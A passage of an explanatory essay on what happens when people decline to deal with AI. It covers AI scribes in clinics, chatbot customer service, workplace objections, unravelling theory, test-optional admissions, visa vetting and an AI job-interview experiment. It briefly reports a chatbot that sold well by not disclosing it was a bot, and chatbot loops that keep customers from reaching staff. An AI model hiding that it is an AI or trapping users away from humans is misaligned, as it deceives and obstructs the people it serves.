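This is well above the 14% to 24% who rejected cookies in the US experiment, even though BizChat's users had reasons to be helpful. They had come through word of mouth or the workshops, and one of the researchers had belonged to the makerspace for years. Participants who agreed to share data also skipped extra work when they could do so with one button. Only 10 completed a survey before using the tool, and 4 did afterwards.

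A sample of 48 users is too small for a precise estimate, and the true rate among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 52%. Romero Lauro and colleagues also did not randomly assign some users a harder way to refuse, so we can't say how much of the 37.5% was due to the design. These entrepreneurs may have been more protective of their business ideas than most people are of their browsing history.

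The BizChat users who refused were withholding research data, and all of them had chosen to try the AI. Protecting them from a penalty was easy because the researchers could run the same software for everyone and just collect less data from those who refused. BizChat is a good model for letting people withhold optional data, but it doesn't show that a human alternative would be as easy to provide.

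### What a low refusal rate can show

If 2% of applicants ask for a human interviewer, the employer learns how many interviewers it needs under its present arrangements, but not whether the other 98% are happy with the AI. Some may not know they can ask, and others may think they won't get the job if they do.

In some schemes, the consent rate doesn't measure people's wishes. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), a field study of cookie notices, included a version whose only option was an "Accept" button, so people who objected to cookies could not click to refuse.

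A low refusal rate is better evidence that people are content with AI processing if the organisation told everyone they could refuse, made refusing as easy as agreeing and disadvantaged no one for it. Suppose an employer gives half its applicants the usual notice, which mentions the human interview in the small print, and gives the other half two equally prominent buttons, one for AI and one for a human. If requests for a human are 2% in the first group and 12% in the second, most applicants who would choose a human don't ask for one under the usual notice. If requests are 2% in both groups, the small print is probably not the reason so few applicants ask.

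The higher figure would also be an imperfect measure of objection to AI. Hiding the accept button on a cookie banner made acceptance fall sharply, but that doesn't show that most people had come to object to cookies. Some of the extra 10% might have been content with the AI and chosen the human because the button was there. They would still be entitled to the choice, but the employer shouldn't assume that they would have suffered without it.

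Offering AI and human interviews through two equal buttons can't remove an applicant's fear of how the employer will interpret her choice. She may want a human interviewer but click "AI interview" because the recruiter will know which button she pressed. Her click would then look the same as a click from someone who preferred the AI.

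## What happens when patients, customers and workers decline to deal with an AI?

Many doctors now use an AI scribe, a tool that records the consultation and drafts the medical note. A patient usually has to refuse it in person, whereas a job applicant can press the "human interview" button in private. The doctor still treats a patient who refuses, so the human alternative is just for the doctor to write the notes. Nearly a third of US physician practices use AI scribes, according to KFF Health News. In Australia, the share of GPs who use them rose from 22% in August 2024 to 40% in November 2025, according to *Off the Record*, a report by the campaign group Digital Rights Watch.

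### How doctors ask

Doctors most often ask for consent aloud at the start of the visit. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes an English pilot in which clinicians typically greeted the patient and asked for explicit consent before they started recording. UCSF Health, a Californian hospital system, tells patients that they can say no or pause the recording at any time.

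Few patients refuse. In a trial led by Great Ormond Street Hospital, 92% were happy to consent, according to NHS Innovation Accelerator's *TORTUS AI*. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure from Kaiser Permanente in California, where fewer than 0.5% of patients refused across more than 2.5 million uses. But Kaiser's standard notice could be a sign, and patients who didn't read the sign hadn't consented.

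A study by Lawrence and colleagues suggests that patients' consent to AI scribes depends heavily on what doctors tell them. It surveyed 103 patients of a New York hospital system who had already encountered a scribe. Given a brief description, 84 (81.6%) consented. When the description also covered the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved, only 57 (55.3%) did, about a third fewer. The patients were volunteers, mostly with degrees, and they were answering a survey rather than a doctor, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

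Some patients seem to agree to recordings they don't want. In *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes*, Shah, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,202 Stanford patients after visits with a scribe. Patients had been free to decline, yet 18.9% said they would not want the doctor to use it again. Some may have changed their minds after trying it. A physician in the New York study suggested that patients may also agree because it is hard to refuse in person: "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?"

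Explaining an AI scribe properly can also take longer than the scribe saves at a first visit, which gives doctors a reason to keep the explanation short. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2026), one of the 17 Toronto-area doctors studied needed two to five minutes to explain the scribe to a new patient, in a visit of 10 to 15 minutes. Heavy users of a scribe in a Hawaiian pilot saved about 1.5 minutes of note-writing per appointment (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*). The pilot produced more than 25,000 notes, but the researchers did not record how many patients refused the scribe.

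Some patients in the Toronto study agreed to the scribe at first and later wanted it turned off. One man didn't want a sensitive problem recorded even though his doctor promised to delete the recording. Another doctor usually works without the scribe, and doesn't mention it, at very sensitive appointments with patients who haven't encountered it before. Some of the New York clinicians relied on a "gut feeling" about who would dislike it.

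A doctor who guesses whether a patient would object to AI spares the patient an awkward refusal only if she guesses right. *Documented patient consent for ambient video monitoring technologies in an academic hospital* found that Black patients had lower odds than white patients of consenting to video monitoring. A doctor who knew this might start guessing by race, though she could ask every patient instead.

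### Patients who lose their appointment

The clearest documented penalty comes from Australia. Information Age's *Kobi refused a doctor's AI. She was told to go elsewhere* reports that Kobi Leins, an expert in AI governance, declined a specialist's AI scribe before her child's appointment. She had reviewed the product's privacy and security in her own work and did not want it to handle her child's data. The practice replied that the specialist's workload made timely assessments impossible without AI, and that she was "welcome to seek an alternative". She lost the appointment but got her deposit back.

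In 2026 a Melbourne psychiatrist was refusing new patients who would not accept an AI scribe, according to Digital Rights Watch's *New report finds AI scribe industry operating with no meaningful oversight* (2026). The psychiatrist advised one of them to get a referral elsewhere, Information Age's *Patients deserve right to refuse AI scribes, watchdog warns* reports.

Turning these patients away was a penalty if the doctors would have seen them before they had AI scribes. Australian rules gave the patients little protection. Except in emergencies, a doctor can turn a patient away for any reason, as long as the doctor helps arrange the patient's ongoing care. The regulator, AHPRA, would not tell Information Age whether doctors should take notes without an AI scribe for patients who refuse one.

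Workload is a weak excuse for an ordinary clinic to turn away patients who refuse an AI scribe. If a doctor sees 20 patients a day and one refuses, the Hawaiian figure implies about a minute and a half of extra writing, or about six minutes if four refuse. A scribe may save far more time for a specialist who writes long assessments, but that specialist could offer patients who refuse a later appointment, which would be a smaller penalty than no appointment.

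Digital Rights Watch wants Australia's privacy regulator to say that patients may refuse an AI scribe without losing care. Patients would also need to know about the scribe before they book, but only 4 of the 60 clinic privacy policies the group read mentioned one.

### The lawsuits over consent

Most of the current US lawsuits involve patients who say nobody asked for their consent. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* describes a November 2025 suit by a San Diego man who learned from his medical notes that he had been recorded. The notes included a statement that he had consented, which he denies. If clinics often record consent that patients never gave, consent rates taken from medical records are too high.

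Patients filed a similar suit against Sutter Health and MemorialCare in April 2026, according to TechTarget. A Pennsylvania case relies on the state's wiretapping law (O'Brien, 2026, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*). In a suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, a parent says that staff never mentioned the scribe and that the vendor used families' conversations to improve its products (Van Alstin, 2026, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). The hospital strongly disputes the allegations.

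If these patients win, others would be more likely to learn that they can refuse, but the win might not protect them when they do. A law that requires consent to a recording doesn't oblige a doctor to treat someone who refuses. Courts may also decide that the recordings don't concern patients at all. In one of the first US rulings, a Washington judge held that exam-room audio is administrative, like handwritten notes, and that patients have no right to it, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*.

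### Customers who want a person

Companies rarely ask customers whether they want to talk to an AI. The AI answers first, and customers who don't want it have to find a way past it. In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated that 37% of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. It also described complaints from customers who got stuck in loops and could not reach a person.

Companies have a motive to leave the loops in place. They often judge automated service by its containment rate, the share of contacts that never reach staff. Unless the company checks, a caller who gives up counts as contained.

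Public bodies publish better figures on waiting. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, cut back its phone service, expecting people to go online. According to the National Audit Office, the average wait for an adviser rose from about 5 minutes in 2018–19 to about 23 minutes in 2023–24. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that HMRC had cut off nearly 44,000 callers after 70 minutes in the queue. HMRC steered people more to web pages than to AI, but callers who needed a person suffered because staffing fell faster than demand.

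The US Social Security Administration expanded its use of an AI phone agent in 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office made 50 test calls to the agency that June. More than half never reached a person, and the average wait was over an hour and a half. The sample was small, and Warren was campaigning against cuts at the agency. The agency reported a much lower average wait, but its figure left out the time people spent waiting for a callback.

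Slow access to staff can also discourage people from using the AI. In experiments by the operations researchers Kagan, Hathaway and Dada, people avoided a chatbot partly because it might fail and leave them to queue for a human anyway. A company that wants customers to try its chatbot may therefore do better if it also gives them quick access to a person.

Some companies that replaced staff have partly reversed course:

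- **Klarna**, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. In 2025 its chief executive said that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human.
- **Commonwealth Bank of Australia** cut 45 jobs in 2025 after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls. The staff union said that calls were rising and that managers were answering phones. The bank apologised and reversed the cuts.

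Two well-known reversals don't show how common reversals are, because a company that cuts staff and is satisfied with the result has little reason to announce it.

Other companies limit or charge for human contact. Frontier Airlines ended live telephone support in 2022 and moved passengers to a chatbot and text-based help. Ryanair has charged passengers €55 for checking in at an airport desk when they could have done so online. Online check-in isn't AI, but the fee shows that a company could charge far more for human help than a few minutes of an employee's time costs.

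Spain has gone further than the EU right to human intervention. A law passed in December 2025 gives customers of large companies a right to personal attention and requires them to answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average. Companies had a year to adapt, so there are no results yet.

### Workers who decline to use AI

A worker who declines to use an AI tool isn't refusing AI processing, since she would be the one using the AI. But her employer still has to decide how to treat her refusal, which is often a matter of principle.

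Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina and a Unitarian Universalist, asked her employer in April 2026 to excuse her from using AI, citing environmental and ethical objections. She consulted an employment lawyer and her local minister to help make her case, according to Religion Clause's *Will Next Battles for Religious Accommodation Be Objections To AI?* (2026). Her employer agreed in mid-May, and she told Business Insider she now writes and reviews her code by hand, as Futurism reports.

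*The right to not use AI at work* (Nugent, 2026) describes the case of David Durman, who helps researchers at the University of Kentucky prepare grant applications. He wrote to the university in late August, with support from the American Humanist Association, arguing that using AI would violate his Humanist beliefs, which require him to take personal responsibility for the morality of his actions. The university approved his request not to use AI on 25 September after finding that it placed no undue burden on his department, and he still does all his duties.

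Both relied on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which requires US employers to accommodate sincere religious beliefs, and some comparable non-religious ones, unless this would cause undue hardship. Both employers agreed, so neither case sets a precedent. Requests like Maus's may be harder to win in court. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* expects engineers to be more difficult to accommodate than people who use AI only for minor parts of their work.

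The protection for religious objections is narrow. A worker who thinks the tool is unreliable, or who doesn't want it to see her drafts, has no religious claim. Even a worker with a good claim has to explain her religious objection to her employer, which makes refusing harder.

Other employers treat AI use as part of the job. Shopify's chief executive told staff in 2025 that the company would add questions about AI use to performance reviews. Meta told employees that reviews would assess their "AI-driven impact" starting in 2026. Coinbase's chief executive said he had given engineers about a week to start using AI coding tools and had fired some who had no good reason for not doing so.

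If Maus worked for an employer that scored AI use, her exemption would be worth little unless it also covered her performance review. Scoring results instead would be fairer, but if her colleagues produce twice as much with AI, their output may become the norm, making her look slow even though she works as well as ever. Some of that gap is an inherent disadvantage of refusing AI. The employer would add to it by marking her down for her method as well as her output.

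### What should the AI do when someone asks for a human?

How difficult it is for a customer to refuse an AI depends largely on how the AI replies. It should say that it is an AI and promptly hand her over to a human, without arguing or asking for reasons. It should pass on what she said only with her permission.

Companies can lose sales by telling customers that they are dealing with an AI. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A chatbot that did not identify itself as a bot sold as much as skilled staff. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Some customers who dealt with the undisclosed bot would presumably have refused if they had known.

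An AI that hands a caller over promptly can still give her useful information. If the wait for a person is 40 minutes and the AI can cancel her card now, it should say so once. Repeating the offer, or asking what she has against AI, pressures her. The AI may ask what the call is about to find the right department, but it should transfer her even if she won't say. If no human is available, it should tell her that and explain when and how she can reach one.

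Permission to pass on the conversation matters because callers may tell a machine things they wouldn't want staff to read. But if the AI passes on nothing, the caller has to start again, which is another penalty for refusing. The AI can solve this by asking whether the caller wants a summary sent ahead. Iverson (2026), in *Respecting your users' dread of the clankers*, similarly advises software designers to ask for each permission when they need it and let users withdraw it later. Designers can, for example, give the model a list of what the user has and hasn't agreed to share. Emergencies are an exception to asking first, since a caller whose life is in danger may not be able to answer.

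The main public documents on how AI models should behave only partly address what happens when someone declines to deal with an AI. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should never deceive users into thinking they are talking to a human, or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. A business can give Claude a different name and personality but can't override these rules. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and must not manipulate them against their own interests. The constitution does not say whether Claude must transfer someone who asks for a human, how quickly it must do so, or whether it may pass on the conversation.

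In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, around five values. Human agency and honesty and transparency both favour telling the caller the truth and respecting her choice, but none of the five values is a rule about handing callers over to a person. Faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI treats as the foundation, doesn't settle the question either, because the business using the AI may want it to keep callers away from staff while the caller wants to speak to them.

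An AI can't transfer callers to a human unless the company has set up a way to do it and instructed the AI to use it. The company should also decide what its staff see when the call arrives. They need to know the caller's problem, but they rarely need to know that she refused to discuss it with an AI.

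## Why do people and institutions read refusal as a bad sign?

A recruiter may think less of an applicant who refuses an AI interview. This is an adverse inference, a conclusion drawn against someone because they refused, and a recruiter can make it without being prejudiced against people who refuse. If weak applicants refuse more often than strong ones, refusing is evidence of weakness, and Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence.

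Suppose that 20 of every 100 applicants are weak, and that 30% of the weak applicants and 10% of the strong ones refuse. Then 6 weak applicants and 8 strong ones refuse, so about 43% of refusers are weak, compared with 20% of all applicants and 16% of those who accept. A recruiter who knows these rates has reason to be more doubtful about refusers. But most refusers are still strong, so an employer that rejects them all turns away more strong applicants than weak ones.

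The inference depends on the difference between the two refusal rates. If 10% of each group refused, a refuser would be no more likely to be weak than anyone else. If another 10% of each group refused because they dislike talking to machines, the probability that a refuser is weak would fall from 43% to 33%.

Recruiters rarely know these rates, and what they believe can change the rates. A strong applicant who expects refusal to raise suspicion may accept an AI interview she would rather avoid. If half of the strong refusers did that, 6 of the remaining 10 refusers would be weak. The recruiter's suspicion would then be more justified, partly because applicants had responded to it.

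### How unravelling works

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently worked out where this process ends. Suppose applicants' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, an AI assessment measures it perfectly at no cost, and the employer values each applicant at its best estimate of their quality.

1. If nobody takes the assessment, the employer values everyone at 50.
2. Everyone above 50 gains by taking it. The refusers now range from 0 to 50, so the employer values them at 25.
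3. Everyone between 25 and 50 now gains by taking it too, and the value of a refuser falls to 12.5.
4. The value keeps halving until only applicants at the very bottom have nothing to gain from the assessment.

In unravelling, an applicant with a quality of 30 chooses to take the assessment, even though she was better off when the employer valued everyone at 50. She takes it because the employer would otherwise group her with lower-quality applicants.

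*Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) applied this argument to personal data, building on a point by the judge Richard Posner. Car insurers were already offering discounts of up to 25% to drivers who accepted a monitor, and Peppet expected insurers to eventually treat refusing one as an admission of bad driving. Privacy law mostly tries to give people control over their information, but this doesn't help here because people with good news use that control to disclose it. One of Peppet's students was frustrated to learn that another woman was telling employers in interviews that she didn't want children for five years. Every other female candidate now had to say something similar or worry about how employers would interpret her silence.

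Sometimes the company learns only that the person agreed. One insurer gave a discount to teenagers whose parents used a device to track their driving, although the insurer never received the data. It took the family's willingness to use the device as a sign of responsibility. An employer could likewise treat acceptance of an AI interview as a sign that an applicant is cooperative or comfortable with technology, even if it ignored the score.

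Some companies have counted on people taking part because refusing would look suspicious. An executive at a firm installing iris scanners in the Mexican city of León predicted that everyone would join, because "opting out actually puts more of a flag on you".

A law against asking for the information doesn't stop the process. If a state forbade employers to request AI assessments, for example, strong applicants could still attach their scores to their CVs. Peppet also considers "don't tell" rules, which forbid people to disclose the information. The US has one for bank examinations, because customers would otherwise abandon banks that kept quiet about their results. But he thinks a general ban on talking about oneself would be bizarre and unconstitutional. The remaining option is a "don't use" rule, which lets people disclose the information but limits what others may do with it.

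### What stops it

Unravelling stops early if taking the assessment is a burden. Suppose the time and discomfort are as bad for an applicant as losing 10 points. If everyone below some level *t* refuses, the employer values refusers at *t*/2. An applicant exactly at *t* gets *t* − 10 by accepting, so she is indifferent when *t* − 10 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 20. Applicants below 20 refuse, and the employer values them at 10.

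Most applicants lose from this arrangement. Everyone would have had 50 without the assessment, so only applicants above 60 gain from it, because only they have more than 50 left after paying the cost. Those between 20 and 60 accept the assessment but end up worse off than if the employer had never introduced it. An acceptance rate of 80% would therefore be poor evidence of how many people are glad to have the assessment.

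Jin and Vasserman's study of car insurance found that the costs of disclosure helped keep refusers' prices from spiralling. Peppet expects these costs to fall as technology improves, which would weaken this protection.

Unravelling also slows when the other side can't tell whether someone is hiding anything. If an employer's records mix applicants who refused an AI interview with applicants whose webcam failed, a missing score is weaker evidence about an applicant's quality. Unravelling also depends on people knowing how bad the hidden fact could be. Before US law required nutrition labels on salad dressing, only low-fat brands used them. Shoppers had no obvious upper limit to assume for the fat in an unlabelled bottle, so very fatty dressings could pass as moderately fatty ones.

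Social norms can protect refusers too. Peppet describes a study of about 3,000 applicants to colleges that made scores on the SAT, a standard admissions test, optional. The highest scorers disclosed, but Black and female applicants were more likely to withhold even reasonably good scores. The researchers suggested that these groups had developed a norm against a test they considered biased. Peppet doubts that norms will often protect economically valuable information, since some people always gain by breaking them.

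### How principled refusers protect the others

Even a small number of people who refuse on principle can prevent unravelling. Suppose the assessment is free again, and a share *p* of applicants refuse whatever their quality. The rest refuse only when refusing benefits them. Let *v* be the value the employer assigns to an applicant who refuses.

Principled refusers have an average quality of 50, because they are a cross-section of all applicants. Among the others, everyone below *v* refuses. They make up *v*/100 of that group, and their average quality is *v*/2. The employer's estimate is correct when the principled refusers raise the average by exactly as much as the others lower it:

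*p*(50 − *v*) = (1 − *p*) × (*v*/100) × (*v*/2)

Multiplying by 200 and rearranging gives (1 − *p*)*v*² + 200*pv* − 10,000*p* = 0. The positive solution is:

*v* = 100√*p* / (1 + √*p*)

The share of all applicants who refuse turns out to be √*p*.

| Applicants who refuse on principle | All applicants who refuse | Value of a refuser |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 10% | 9 |
| 10% | 32% | 24 |
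| 25% | 50% | 33 |
| 50% | 71% | 41 |

The first few principled refusers make the most difference. When 1% of applicants refuse on principle, another 9% can also refuse, and the employer can't tell the two groups apart. When 10% refuse on principle, a refuser's value rises to 24.

This protection leaves the principled refusers worse off. When they make up 10% of applicants, their average quality is 50 but the employer values them at 24, so they lose an average of 26 points each. Out of 1,000 applicants, the 100 principled refusers lose about 2,600 points in total, and the 216 other refusers gain the same amount. The best principled refusers lose the most, with someone of quality 80 losing 56 points. If many of them decided that this was too much and only 1% of applicants still refused on principle, the employer would value each refuser at 9, and those who still refused on principle would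 lose even more.

Asking refusers for their reasons can destroy the protection, so an employer has a reason not to ask, even if the question seems considerate. If principled refusers could prove their motives, for instance with a letter from a minister, the employer would value them at 50. The employer would then know that the remaining refusers had refused because refusing benefited them, and unravelling would start again among them.

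The formula assumes that people who refuse on principle are as good as everyone else on average. The better they are, the more they raise the value of the whole group. Surveys of job seekers have not settled whether the assumption is right, because they measure whether people say they would refuse but not how well they would do the job.

### Do people really assume the worst?

Unravelling requires the receiver to think carefully about what silence means. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested whether people do this in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, in which 324 participants played a game in pairs for 45 rounds. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could report it truthfully or say nothing. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for guessing accurately, and senders earned more when the guess was high. According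 to the theory, every sender with a 2 or higher should report it, and receivers should take silence to mean 1.

Senders reported a 4 or a 5 more than 90% of the time, but a 2 only 44.5% of the time. When players got no feedback, receivers who heard nothing guessed about 2.2 or 2.3 on average, so a sender with a 2 did slightly better by keeping quiet. In a version with ten secret numbers, receivers guessed 3.4 on average when the sender was silent, but the true average was 2.6. Multiplying the stakes by ten did not noticeably improve receivers' decisions.

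Receivers' guesses improved with feedback. In some sessions, Jin and colleagues told both players the secret number after every round, even when the sender had kept quiet. By the last 15 rounds, receivers in these sessions had almost stopped overestimating silent senders, and play was close to full unravelling. Players who saw only overall statistics towards the end did not improve in the same way. In the journal version, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) conclude that many receivers are not sceptical enough "in the absence of repeated feedback".

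In seven experiments reported in *Hiding personal information reveals the worst*, Harvard Business School psychologists John, Barasz and Norton (2016) found that people judged someone negatively for choosing to withhold information, because they trusted that person less. This seems to contradict the suggestion that people are too kind to refusers.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Research gives edge to fessing up*, Leslie John described an experiment in which participants chose between two possible dates. The first had admitted to very unappealing behaviour, such as frequently not telling partners about a sexually transmitted disease. The second had made equally bad admissions but left some questions unanswered, so this person was at worst as bad as the first. Participants still preferred the one who had answered everything. Discover reported a similar hiring experiment, in which people acting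 as employers preferred a candidate who admitted using drugs over one who didn't answer the question.

The researchers also tested whether distrust affected what people did with money. One player received $5 and could pass any amount of it to a second player. The researchers tripled that amount, and the second player decided how much to return. People passed less to players who had declined to answer personal questions, and got less back as a result.

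Another hiring experiment helps explain how both sets of results can be true. Two candidates were asked for the worst grade they had ever received in an exam. One answered "F", and the other declined to say. Participants trusted the first candidate more and preferred to hire them, yet guessed that the second candidate's worst grade was significantly higher than an F. They could hardly have guessed lower, since F is the lowest grade, but under full unravelling they should have assumed that the second candidate had an F too.

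People in both studies therefore judged the hidden fact fairly generously. In the number game, that fact was assigned by chance and silence was an ordinary move, so receivers had little reason to judge the sender's character. Job applicants and dates, however, can be judged on their character. Harvard Magazine's *The Company We Keep*, which discussed the two studies together, drew a similar contrast between how silence harms individuals and businesses. An employer may overrate the ability of an applicant who withholds something but underrate her honesty.

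It is less clear that people would distrust someone for refusing an AI interview. John limits the finding to cases where others expect an answer, such as a direct question on an application form. An applicant who asks for a human interviewer can still answer every question, so she hasn't hidden anything. None of the experiments described here tested that situation. They more closely resemble the case of an applicant who leaves a box for her social media profile blank, because the recruiter can see that she chose not to fill it in.

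People also seem to misjudge how much withholding information harms them. When John and colleagues let participants choose what to reveal, participants often hid unflattering facts that would have harmed them less if admitted. John suspects this is because people see others' shock at a confession but don't see the trust they lose by keeping quiet. People who say they suffered no penalty for refusing may not have noticed one.

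How accurately institutions learn to read refusal depends on the feedback they get. A car insurer sees how many accidents its unmonitored drivers have, so it can work out what refusing monitoring predicts, or train a model on those records to do so. An employer that rejects everyone who refuses never finds out how they would have performed, so its own records can't correct any excessive suspicion it started with.

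### Universities that promise not to mind

US universities have tried to stop unravelling by promising not to count missing test scores against applicants. In the 2021–22 admissions season, 95% of the colleges using a shared application system did not require scores. The University of Southern California told applicants that they would "not be penalized or put at a disadvantage" for leaving theirs out. Reports suggest that fewer than half of the US applicants who applied early in autumn 2022 submitted scores, although unravelling theory predicts that nearly everyone would.

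*Test-Optional Admissions* (Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, 2023) explains this with a model in which a college can commit in advance to the score it will assume for applicants who don't submit one. Applicants submit only if their real score is higher. Under the paper's "no adverse inference" rule, the college assumes the average score of applicants with similar records and ignores what the decision not to submit implies.

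Suppose applicants with a certain school record average 1400 on the SAT. If the college assumes a score of 1400 for anyone with that record who withholds theirs, everyone below 1400 withholds, and the college overestimates all of them. In the earlier example with quality from 0 to 100, an employer that promised to value refusers at 50 would attract refusals from everyone below 50, whose true average would be 25. The promise prevents unravelling only because the employer accepts overvaluing the people who refuse.

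Dessein and colleagues suggest that a college might accept less information about applicants because of social pressure. A college that admits a talented fencer with a low score over an applicant with a high score may face criticism. If neither score is visible, critics have less to object to. This benefits applicants whom the college likes more than the public does.

An optional policy can also hurt applicants. In another of their examples, a college wants students from New Jersey only if they score above 55, but the public would accept anyone above 25. When all scores are visible, the college compromises on a cutoff of, say, 40. If scores are optional, it could assume a score of 50 for those who withhold and reject them all. Applicants between 40 and 50 would lose their places, and the public couldn't distinguish them from much weaker ones. So even when a test is optional, an applicant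 needs to know what the college will assume if she doesn't take it.

Competition makes it harder to keep a promise to treat refusers kindly. If a college admits people without scores while its rivals require them, applicants who withheld low scores are the most likely to accept its offer, because they have fewer alternatives. An employer that made such a promise could face the same problem if its competitors assessed everyone. Dessein and colleagues show that this can lead colleges to copy their rivals' policies, although in some cases it leads them to choose different ones.

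Dartmouth College has unusually good data on how withholding test scores affected applicants. Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025), in *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*, found that 46% of applicants withheld their scores when Dartmouth made them optional. About a fifth of these 26,000 people had sent their scores when they took the test and later asked Dartmouth not to use them. The admissions office ignored these scores, but the researchers could look them up afterwards and compare applicants with similar scores who had and had not withheld them.

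Among less advantaged applicants with scores of at least 1420, they estimate that 10.2% of those who submitted their scores got in, compared with 2.9% of those who withheld them. The less advantaged group included applicants from poorer neighbourhoods, struggling schools or families in which nobody had been to college. High-scoring applicants from more advantaged backgrounds gained much less from submitting.

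Many of the less advantaged applicants had misjudged how Dartmouth would read their scores. The typical enrolled student had 1520, so a score of 1400 looked poor. But admissions officers compared scores with those typical of the applicant's school. When Dartmouth still required scores, it admitted 8.0% of less advantaged applicants who scored between 1400 and 1440, and 3.8% of other applicants in that range.

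This gap could have arisen without the officers thinking badly of anyone. They already knew how to interpret grades from schools that sent many applicants, but a high score might have been their only evidence that someone from an unfamiliar school was exceptional. Withholding that score would have removed the evidence, even if the officers inferred nothing bad from its absence. Withholding slightly helped applicants with low scores, which would not have happened if the officers had assumed the worst about everyone who withheld.

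The estimates assume that the withheld scores the researchers could see were typical of those they couldn't. Applicants who submitted scores may also have differed in ways the data don't capture, so part of the gap may have another cause. Dartmouth found the evidence strong enough to require scores again, KQED reported.

Strong applicants who refuse an AI interview could lose out in the same way, even if the employer keeps its promise not to judge them for refusing. To prevent this, the human alternative would have to give them an equally good chance to show what they can do. An applicant from a little-known college who would have done well in the AI interview gains little from a ten-minute chat if the recruiter then relies on the applicant's CV.

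### Visa applicants with little to show online

On 30 May 2025, the US State Department's *Enhanced vetting for All Nonimmigrant Visa Applicants Traveling to Harvard University* (2025) instructed visa officers to review the online presence of anyone applying for a temporary visa to travel to Harvard. Officers were to consider whether "the lack of any online presence", or having accounts set to private, might reflect evasiveness and call the applicant's credibility into question.

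A second cable, dated 18 June, extended the checks to all student and exchange visas. A transcription circulated among immigration lawyers as the State Department's *Expanding Screening and Vetting for FMJ Applicants* (2025). It distinguishes between two groups that news coverage can easily run together:

- **People with private accounts.** Officers must ask applicants to make their accounts public and warn them that limited visibility "could be construed as an effort to evade or hide certain activity". Hansler, who saw the cable for CNN, quoted the same words. If an account stays private, the officer must consider whether this reflects evasiveness or otherwise damages the applicant's credibility.
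- **People with no visible accounts.** The June cable doesn't repeat the May wording about lacking any online presence. It says that local embassy staff can help officers to assess the credibility of such applicants.

An applicant must convince the officer that she is credible, and the officer should refuse her if any doubt remains. Even a mild suspicion can therefore decide the case, although neither cable orders officers to refuse a visa just because they find nothing online. By December 2025 the government had extended the checks to H-1B skilled workers and their families, according to Envoy Global's *Department of State Announces Social Media Vetting for Student Visa Applicants* (2025).

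The cables don't include figures for how often dangerous and harmless applicants keep their accounts private, but by Bayes' rule, nearly everyone with a private account is probably harmless. Suppose that one applicant in 1,000 is a real threat, and that half of the threats and 20% of everyone else keep their accounts private. An applicant with a private account would then have about a 0.25% chance of being a threat, and refusing all such applicants would turn away about 400 harmless people for each dangerous one. A private account would be 2.5 times as common among threats as among other applicants, making it nearly as strong evidence as refusal in the hiring example, where the ratio was 3. The probability is much lower here because threats are far rarer than weak applicants.

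Before applicants were instructed to make their accounts public, a private account was an ordinary setting that people chose for all sorts of reasons. Once most applicants have complied, those who haven't stand out, as the last refusers do when a market unravels. Someone with a private account can at least avoid suspicion by opening it to the officer, but someone who has never used social media has nothing to open and no easy way to prove it.

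## What happens when job applicants may choose a human interviewer over an AI?

A recruiter who marks applicants down for refusing an AI interview is assuming that weaker applicants refuse more often. The economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel were able to check this with thousands of people applying for real jobs. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Before the experiment began, they registered its design in *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), under which some applicants would get a human interviewer, some would get an AI, and some could choose.

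### How the experiment worked

The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. A computer randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human and 13,396 to a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level and paid roughly $280 to $435 a month. About a quarter of the applicants walked into a recruitment centre, and the rest applied online and interviewed by phone.

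The AI, a voice agent called Anna, used the same interview guide as the human recruiters. It told applicants at the start of the call that it was an AI and that a human would make the hiring decision. After the interview, applicants took a test of English and analytical skills, and a recruiter then reviewed the interview and the scores. Applicants who chose a human were refusing only the AI interview, since humans made all the hiring decisions.

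*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel 2026) reports that applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get a job offer. They were also more likely to start the job and stay in it, and those hired were no less productive. The underlying offer rates, given in the paper's earlier version (Jabarian and Henkel 2025), were 9.73% for applicants assigned to the AI and 8.70% for those assigned to a human. In Jabarian and Henkel's survey of the firm's recruiters, only 15% predicted that the AI would lead to more offers.

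The most likely explanation is that the AI ran more thorough interviews. It covered a median of nine topics, while human recruiters covered five. The recruiters more often ended an interview early because the applicant didn't meet a requirement.

### Most applicants chose the AI

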